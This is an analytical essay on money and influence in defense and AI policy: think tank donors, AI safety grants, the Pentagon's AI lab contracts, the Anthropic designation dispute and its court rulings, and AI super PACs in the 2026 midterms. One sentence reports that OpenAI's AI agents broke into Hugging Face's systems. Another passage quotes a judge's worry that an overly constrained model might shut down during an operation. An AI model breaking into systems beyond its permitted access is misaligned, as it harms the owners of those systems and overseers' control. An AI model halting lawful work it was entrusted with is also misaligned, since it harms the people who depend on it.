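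The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which had received at least $2.2 million from contractors in a year, published a study that proposed a strategic reserve of munitions. Newspapers cited the study widely without mentioning the donors, some of whom would supply the munitions. The proposal may still have been right, since Ukraine was firing shells faster than Western factories could make them, and an analyst with no contractor funding could have made the same recommendation.

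### What analysts say about their donors

The political scientists Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) interviewed people who had worked in think tanks to learn what happens inside them, which counting mentions cannot show. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, they also studied the funding of 45 leading think tanks around the world. All 45 had accepted money from companies that work on nuclear weapons or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. This result is less striking because those governments include every member of NATO. The companies had given to 58 percent of the think tanks.

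The researchers then interviewed nine current or former analysts and four people who had managed grants for donors. Quincy's 2025 study refers to interviews with "dozens" of think tank staff, which exaggerates the evidence. The researchers found some of the thirteen interviewees through others and did not claim that the group represented the whole field.

Direct censorship was rare but did happen. One researcher resigned after a director canceled a project under pressure from its main funder. Another had worked at an institute that closed when its largest donor, a government, withdrew its grant. The interviewee believed the government did so because the institute had criticized nuclear deterrence.

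Self-censorship was much more common, and all but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to it. When asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, one answered "all the time". A manager who handled sponsorship for a weapons company expressed little interest in the research itself. The company wanted a respectable reputation, and it hoped that analysts who took its money would hesitate to contradict its interests.

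The researchers thought donors influenced the choice of topics most. An institute that depends on project grants will spend most of its time on the questions its donors want studied. Analysts could not find funding for work that questioned nuclear deterrence, so few people did any. Stanford professors had faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when the Pentagon funded whichever of their interests it found useful.

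The interviewees disagreed about what protects an analyst. One thought that having many donors increased intellectual freedom, but another said it forced authors to water down their conclusions until nobody could object. A third felt fairly secure because the institute's main funder could not easily withdraw its money.

### Influence and selection

A donor can change what an analyst writes, or it can support the career of an analyst who already agrees with it. Suppose ten analysts study a new missile, and five favor it while five oppose it. The missile's maker pays for the work of the five in favor. Three of the opponents fail to find funding and leave the field, so Congress hears five experts in favor and two against. No analyst has changed their mind or written anything they don't believe, but the missile now appears to have much broader expert support.

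The institutes' usual defense is mainly that donors don't influence their scholars' conclusions. A CSIS spokesperson told Quincy that the institute had "a diverse funding base" and that its scholars' conclusions were "theirs alone". Even if that is true of every scholar, CSIS could still choose whom to hire and what to study in ways that suit its donors. The Atlantic Council has let donors comment on drafts. In one case, the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates read a report on Iran before publication, and its author accepted some small changes but kept her main argument.

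Better evidence would come from following the same analysts over time. If they changed their conclusions soon after a contractor began or stopped funding them, and similar analysts elsewhere did not, the money probably influenced them. If their views stayed the same and only the number of analysts on each side changed, selection would be the better explanation. This comparison is most useful when a donor leaves for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinions. The Hewlett and MacArthur foundations recently stopped funding work on nuclear risk because they saw too little progress, according to a Wilson Center publication. Researchers could compare what the foundations' grantees wrote before and after the funding ended.

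The Heritage Foundation was once among the largest recipients of contractor money, but by 2023 it had decided to refuse such donations, and its president said he was ready to confront defense contractors. The decision may have freed its analysts to criticize the industry. It is equally possible that its leaders had already become more skeptical of military spending and no longer wanted the money.

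Secrecy makes such comparisons difficult. An article on nuclear weapons makers' donations in Quincy's magazine, *Responsible Statecraft* (2021), conceded that nobody knew how the money had affected the institutes' work, partly because few of them disclose who paid for a particular report. Institutes in the United States disclose less about their funding than those in many other places. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) found that 35 percent of the North American institutes that answered a survey disclosed their funding, compared with 67 percent in Asia.

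Even when the donor is known, a donation's effect on policy can be hard to find. In 2019 the United States withdrew from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Analysts at Heritage, which had received money from Raytheon, had argued for leaving, and Raytheon then reportedly won 44 missile contracts worth more than $500 million. But the Obama administration had accused Russia of breaking the treaty in 2014, and China, which had never signed it, was building the kind of missiles the treaty banned. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, had also wanted to leave for years. The United States would very probably have withdrawn even if Heritage had published nothing.

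### Eric Schmidt's three roles

In AI policy, the same person has sometimes advised the government, invested in AI companies and funded a think tank. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sell computing services to the government. While he led the commission, Schmidt continued to invest in AI companies, including Rebellion Defense, which made software for the Pentagon. When the commission closed in 2021, he founded and funded a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to carry on its work.

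The commission's final report warned that China could overtake the United States in AI and called for much higher federal spending on AI. It also opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, which some governments and many campaigners had proposed. Schmidt and several other commissioners stood to gain from this advice. However, American officials had already declined to support such a ban under both Obama and Trump, so US policy on the ban would almost certainly have been the same without the commission.

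The commercial explanation does not fit some of the commission's other recommendations well. The commission called for a public commitment that only humans could order the use of nuclear weapons, and for tighter limits on selling chip-making equipment to China, which would cost American companies business. Congress had asked the commissioners how to advance AI for national security, a question that, like Team B's, favored one kind of answer.

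### AI grants in 2025 and 2026

AI policy research now has several kinds of donor with different aims. Quincy's study counts Palantir as a contractor but has no category for AI labs, investors or foundations, so it gives no total for funding from AI donors. Some individual grants are very large compared with arms industry donations. In September 2025 the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave RAND a three-year, $10 million grant to develop tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. That is about $3.3 million a year, nearly half of what Quincy found all the large contractors gave to 75 institutes in 2024.

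The foundation funds work that favors caution about AI, but its money can filter opinion in the same way. Its *Request for Proposals*, due in January 2026, offered grants, typically of $200,000 to $2 million a year, for work that reduces catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A researcher who thinks those risks are exaggerated has little reason to apply. The grants last one or two years, so recipients must soon apply again.

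These donors also have critics who suspect a commercial motive. In the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reports that allies of Anthropic support organizations that warn about AI. Shared beliefs could explain much of this support, since Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk several years before Anthropic was founded in 2021.

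However, funding for the labs' critics could become more closely tied to the labs' value. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Some of that money would pay for outside scrutiny of the labs. Coefficient Giving already funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood's $36 million grant is more than the total Quincy found that contractors gave to fifty think tanks over five years. If donors hold their wealth in lab shares, a rule that halved the value of those shares would also reduce the money available to the labs' critics.

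Chip makers have a different interest, because limits on exports to China reduce their sales. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes widespread fear among think tank staff who publish work that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, would dislike. His account, excerpted in *Steven Adler reports that NVIDIA is attempting to stifle pro-export-control speach*, mentions rumors of attempted firings and hostile press stories but no "smoking gun". Fear could make analysts avoid writing about export controls even if Nvidia has done nothing.

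Technology investors and weapons start-ups often make their case under their own names, so readers can at least see who benefits. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes a 7,000-word policy paper from Anduril and demands for looser Pentagon rules from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with large stakes in defense technology. The labs and their backers have instead put much of their political money into elections. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

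None of these grants has yet clearly determined whether the government adopted a restraint on AI. Because the donors disagree, experts are less likely to all lean one way, as they did on nuclear deterrence, where critics had few wealthy supporters. But a debate funded by rich donors can still leave out views that none of them will pay for. RAND's tests may provide some evidence of how independent such research is, particularly if RAND finds that AI systems are less dangerous than the foundation funding the work believes.

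## The Pentagon's contracts with AI labs and the dispute with Anthropic

In 2025 four frontier labs signed contracts with the Pentagon to adapt their models for military use. Within a year the Pentagon had cut off one of them, Anthropic, after the company refused to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its model, Claude. Here a supplier defended limits that the government opposed, whereas in most of the historical cases critics suspected contractors of pushing the government away from restraint.

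### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to pick out vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. Thousands of its employees signed a letter in the spring of 2018 asking the company to stay out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

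The protest changed Google's conduct, but other companies took over the Pentagon's work. Palantir, a data analysis company, built a targeting and intelligence system under the Maven name. Google's employees had less success in 2024, when the company fired dozens of workers after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them protect national security. OpenAI had removed its ban on military use a year earlier. Such promises bind only the companies that make them, and they are harder to keep when competitors will take the work.

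### Contracts outside the ordinary rules

The Pentagon hired the four labs through other transaction agreements, according to The Decoder. These contracts are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. An ordinary contract may require a company to change its accounting and give up some rights to its inventions, which puts off companies with plenty of other customers. Other transaction agreements let officials negotiate most of these terms. If companies competed for the prototype contract and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give the winner a production contract, which may be much larger, without another competition.

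The Pentagon committed about $18 billion through such agreements in fiscal 2024, far more than a decade earlier. The public record of this spending is poor, partly because much of the money goes to consortia, groups of companies whose manager distributes the work, and federal spending records often name only the manager. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, says the Pentagon often hides even basic facts about its AI systems from Congress and the public, including which ones it is adopting and whether they are safe.

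The Intercept, a news site, had to sue to obtain more than 400 pages of the labs' contracts with the Pentagon, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), by the site's reporter Biddle, describes the contracts.

### What the labs agreed to in 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million over two years (CDAO 2025). The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence, decision-making and "warfighting".

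These contracts require much closer cooperation than a sale of office software, where the seller leaves the customer to decide what to do with the product. All four have a clause under which the lab and the Pentagon share information with each other. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of data, told Biddle that the terms have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The arrangement resembles MIT's Cold War laboratories more than an ordinary software license, although the redactions make it hard to know how much of this work has taken place.

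The labs also agreed to forecast the risks of future AI models for the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls this a conflict of interest and wants independent experts to do the work. A lab could exaggerate what foreign models will do, as the Air Force did with Soviet missiles during the missile gap, or play down the dangers of its own models. But few people outside the labs know what their next models can do, so the Pentagon has good reason to ask them, though it would be safer if it also asked people with no financial interest in the answer.

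Developers train their models to decline some requests, such as help with making a weapon, but the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase comes from a disputed clause of an amended contract in Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract leaves it out. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Pentagon clearly wanted the clause, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI ever accepted it.

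### The demand for "any lawful use"

Before the dispute, Anthropic was one of the Pentagon's closest AI suppliers. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. These facts, and most of what follows about the negotiations, come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human approval. These limits were only written terms, because Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block uses it objected to.

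In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits before Claude could join GenAI.mil, a new AI platform for the whole department. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Much of the dispute depended on what the law allows. No American law bans autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy calls for human judgment over the use of force, but a defense secretary can rewrite that policy. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, government agencies have bought phone location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. An analyst could use these records to follow a few people, but an AI model could use them to compile profiles of millions. A contract that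 permits every lawful use would allow this unless the law changed.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude products an enemy might use for spying or sabotage. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to fill defense orders. These threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered the armed forces and the second that they needed it.

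Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

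Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on March 3. He relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, called the company an unacceptable risk. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

In his memo, Michael complained that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during a war, had quarreled with the Pentagon in the press and wanted to approve military operations. He later explained that the last complaint referred to a December meeting where Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon could call the company to request an exception to its limits. Anthropic meant this as a concession, but a commander could reasonably object to phoning a supplier during an attack.

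Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about using Claude in a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor was Palantir. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic, to use their AI technology on its classified networks (DefenseScoop, 2026).

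### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. The details given below about the appeals ruling come from *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on the AI news site Bot Mutiny that quotes the opinion at length.

| | Federal district court in California, August 27 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
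|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on buying sensitive military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An adversary sabotages or subverts a system | Any person manipulates a product so as to deny its function |
| Why Hegseth acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term he thought essential |
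| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic could sabotage anything. Once the Pentagon installs a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, but argued that it could not trust Anthropic.

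Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted that argument. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, and Michael had kept negotiating after the designation. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model for finding security flaws in software. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using it.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court majority that Anthropic's good intentions did not matter, because the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic might be unable to change an installed model, but it shapes the behavior of every new version through training, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his main worry, the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly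 constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed out that the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", which suggests that it means deliberate deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She also warned that the majority's reading would let a defense secretary make the same threat against whichever company replaced Anthropic. Every developer shapes its models through training, so the definition could cover any of them.

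The appeals court accepted that the 2010 law defines risk more narrowly, so both rulings can stand. The two rulings' accounts of Hegseth's motive are harder to reconcile. Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without losing its clearance, and lost its place only when it refused the new terms, which fits the appeals court's explanation. Lin's explanation fits the timing of the designation, which Hegseth raised only after the dispute became public, although the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years.

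Both motives probably played a part. The refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, which it had a right to do, but not why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. That order did nothing to protect military systems. Lin blocked it and Trump's government-wide ban, but the appeals ruling still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including those that contractors supply.

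On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

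### An elected government and a private supplier

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove Amodei. This holds even if Anthropic is not a saboteur. An aircraft maker does not choose which targets its planes may bomb. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses. If a few labs could write military policy into their terms of sale, they would come close to the "scientific-technological elite" that Eisenhower feared.

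Anthropic's strongest argument is that people should be free not to help with a use they think is wrong or unsafe. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and its developers were well placed to judge that. He did not claim a right to stop the military from building such weapons with another company's model, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

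These positions are compatible as long as the government has other suppliers and a company that refuses loses only the contract. If one lab's model were indispensable, the lab's refusal would amount to a veto over military policy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking such a veto, but he had also told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. If the government can ruin a company for refusing, the company has little freedom to refuse.

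Congress could settle the dispute by defining which uses are lawful. A law would bind the Pentagon whatever model it used, so no lab would lose business by insisting on the same limit. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, added a provision to the annual defense bill that would keep humans in charge of lethal force. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put such limits in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

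### How hard it was to replace Claude

In early March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. On September 10, about a week after that deadline, Michael estimated that 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work in Palantir's Maven system had moved months earlier. Replacing Claude took long enough that a sudden break would have been risky, which explains why Hegseth demanded six more months of service from a company he had just called a threat, but it was still much easier than replacing the only company that can build a tank.

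Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so he had a reason to criticize Claude. Another official told Vincent that work that took him four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. He blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not let him build AI agents or connect the software to his email, so his comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

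Michael also admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whichever company made it. The switch to several suppliers strengthened the Pentagon's bargaining position. Mergers in the 1990s left it with fewer companies to choose from for many weapons, but in AI it can still make several labs compete for its business.

The Pentagon had power over Anthropic even though it was a small customer. It could pay Anthropic at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone, at least twenty times what the Pentagon could pay in a year. Most of that loss would have come from other customers. More than a hundred businesses told Anthropic they were worried about the designation, and some defense contractors began looking for other models.

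Anthropic also had some power, because the administration wanted access to Mythos within weeks of banning the company. A lab with the best model for an important task can evidently remain useful to officials who have publicly condemned it, but only until a competitor catches up.

### Who opposed the limits

Anthropic's two limits differ from the restraints in the historical cases because a company proposed them. But the Pentagon had accepted them for about two years, so the government was in effect restraining itself by contract. It then insisted on ending that restraint, at least formally. Hegseth did not announce a plan to use Claude for either of the uses they ruled out, and may mainly have wanted to establish that no supplier could tell him what to do.

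The pressure came from the top of the government. OpenAI, Google and xAI stood to gain Anthropic's share of the work, but there is no sign that any of them asked for the designation. Several technology trade associations supported Anthropic in court because they feared their members could be next. The appeals court's docket lists only one outside brief supporting the government, from Thayer.

Employees of rival labs objected too. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies warned that the penalties would discourage experts from openly debating the technology's risks. OpenAI and Google employees filed a similar brief in Washington. On March 6, protesters displayed models of killer robots in front of the Capitol. Unlike the Maven protest in 2018, these efforts did not persuade any lab to give up its military work.

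Hegseth would very probably have demanded the new terms whatever the labs did, since he applied them to every AI contract. But cutting off Anthropic was practical only because its competitors were willing to take its place. If all four labs had insisted on the same two limits, he would have had to negotiate, try to compel one of them or do without the best models. The labs would have struggled to arrange a joint refusal, because competitors who agree on terms of sale risk breaking antitrust law.

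## AI industry lobbying and the 2026 elections

The labs that compete for Pentagon contracts also compete for influence over Congress, and they disagree about regulation. Before the 2026 midterm elections, technology investors and OpenAI's president funded a campaign for light regulation, while Anthropic supported a rival campaign for stronger safeguards. The first campaign wanted Congress to override the growing number of state AI laws, which were the main restraint at stake. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, so the elections tested whether the industry's money could outweigh public opinion.

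### What the companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later, and OpenAI's from $560,000 to $1 million.

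POGO's total may be somewhat high. Its growth rates imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the figures for that quarter in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have counted the fees of outside lobbying firms twice, by adding those firms' reports to company totals that normally already include the fees.

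Even on POGO's count, these sums are ordinary for Washington. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, though Meta also lobbies on matters such as privacy and content moderation. In the late 1990s, the six largest arms makers spent about $50 million over two years, or roughly $1 million per company each quarter. Prices have about doubled since then, so after inflation the three AI companies each spend slightly more than those arms makers did.

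These totals include more than lobbying against regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress that they had lobbied on copyright, cloud computing and defense procurement, among other subjects. Anthropic also lobbied on AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Most people who lobby on AI do not work for the AI industry. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* found that more than 3,500 lobbyists reported working on the subject in 2025, and that software and services companies accounted for 30 percent of them. Hospitals, banks and film studios also have an interest in how AI is regulated.

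### Two networks of super PACs

The larger sums went into elections, mostly through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give money to candidates, so they usually buy advertisements for or against them. Two networks did most of the spending. The details below come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*; Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*; and the public radio station WYSU (2026).

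| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | August 2025, with about $100 million | Some months later, to oppose Leading the Future |
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, $20 million to a related nonprofit; Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Aim | Light regulation under one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no override of state laws without them |

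Each network had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future copied this design from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward friendly candidates in both parties and punish hostile ones. Congress passed a major cryptocurrency law in 2025.

Anthropic required that its $20 million gift to the nonprofit not pay for election campaigns. The condition may not have made much difference, because the nonprofit could use the gift for other work and spend more of its remaining money on elections. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million in one quarter to a super PAC that spent heavily in a New York primary.

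Groups favoring AI safeguards raised far less overall than those opposing regulation, though Public First spent millions on the side of safeguards. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for safeguards, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November 2025. His defeat would have shown other state legislators that proposing a similar bill might hurt their own political careers.

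Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) puts the support from all AI safety super PACs at $19 million. By either count, his supporters in the industry spent about twice as much as his opponents, but he lost to Micah Lasher, whom neither side had backed with large sums. Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote and told the two AI companies on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

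Bores lost, as Leading the Future had wanted, but the network gained little for its money because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Its attack may have cost Bores some votes, but it also made him the best-known candidate on the issue and probably attracted most of the money that Public First spent on him. It is therefore unclear whether he would have done better if both networks had ignored the race.

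Brad Carson, who leads Public First, called the result a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", according to an article carried by Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. He argued that pressure from his network had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Carson had a motive to present the loss favorably, because he had just spent $15 million on a losing candidate and needed to reassure his donors. OpenAI did distance itself, but it had other reasons to do so, since voters were turning against the industry.

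### Safe seats and competitive seats

Outside New York, both networks could claim strong results in the primaries. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won, and two were still waiting for their elections. Public First had lost only one of its eleven races, the one involving Bores. Zac Moffatt, a strategist for Leading the Future, told Fox News earlier in the year that the network's success had let it expand into more races.

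A super PAC's win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because the PAC can raise that rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 percent, but White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates.

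The AI networks were even more cautious in the general election. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but five days before the vote Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Donating to a candidate who is certain to win cannot change who holds the seat, but it may make the new member more willing to talk to lobbyists.

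In the largest exception, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans whom either network had supported in close races also lost. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

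Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the losses are weaker evidence than these statements suggest, because the elections went badly for Republicans everywhere. Soon after the vote, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) put Democrats ahead by 256 seats to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate. Public First's own Republicans, who had favored stronger safeguards, also lost. According to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), AI was rarely the main issue in these campaigns.

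Before the election, the networks mostly stayed out of the races that would decide control of Congress, even though they had tens of millions of dollars. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. Its strategists may have been saving money for the next Congress, but Sledge's interviewees thought the strategists had realized how unpopular AI had become. In South Carolina, the industry's support gave Andrews a line of attack.

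### Overriding state laws

Leading the Future mainly wanted a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. AI companies reasonably object that following fifty sets of rules is impractical, particularly for small firms. But Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so if it canceled the state laws without replacing them, developers would escape most of the rules written specifically for AI.

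The AI industry has not yet managed to block state regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and six months later states were passing more AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

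Supporters of an override then began offering more in return. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and a leading House Democrat undercut the draft within days. Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would also override state laws but would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

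Whether a federal override weakens restraints on the labs therefore depends on what Congress puts in place of the state rules. A national law that can keep a dangerous model off the market may restrain the labs more than a state law that requires them to publish a safety plan.

Democrats will have more power to decide that when they take control of both chambers in January, but they disagree among themselves. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes one group that wants to compromise with Republicans and another that wants sweeping regulation. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must also survive Trump's veto. Londono writes for the libertarian Cato Institute and hopes the veto will keep regulation light. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so by WilmerHale's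 count a united Democratic party would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate.

### China as an argument against regulation

Trump justified his order on state laws by comparing the United States with China. "We have to be unified. China is unified," he said at the signing, as quoted in a news report that The Greek Courier (2026) republished. He added that China needed only one vote, President Xi Jinping's. According to the same report, Leading the Future backs this view financially.

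Supporters of overriding state AI laws argue that Chinese companies answer to one government while American companies must satisfy many, so state laws will slow American AI and let China take the lead. China does have capable AI companies, so this is not threat inflation like the missile gap. But the rivalry is a weak argument for a permissive national law, because a strict one would unify American rules just as well. China also regulates its own industry, and requires companies to register public chatbots with the authorities before releasing them. Supporters of an override would need to show that laws like New York's slow the labs enough to matter, and a duty to publish a safety plan probably does not.

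Nvidia, by contrast, loses customers when relations with China worsen, because American export controls limit its sales to Chinese labs. It has lobbied for looser controls. Lockheed could not sell fighters to the Soviet Union, so it had nothing to lose commercially from hostility between Washington and Moscow.

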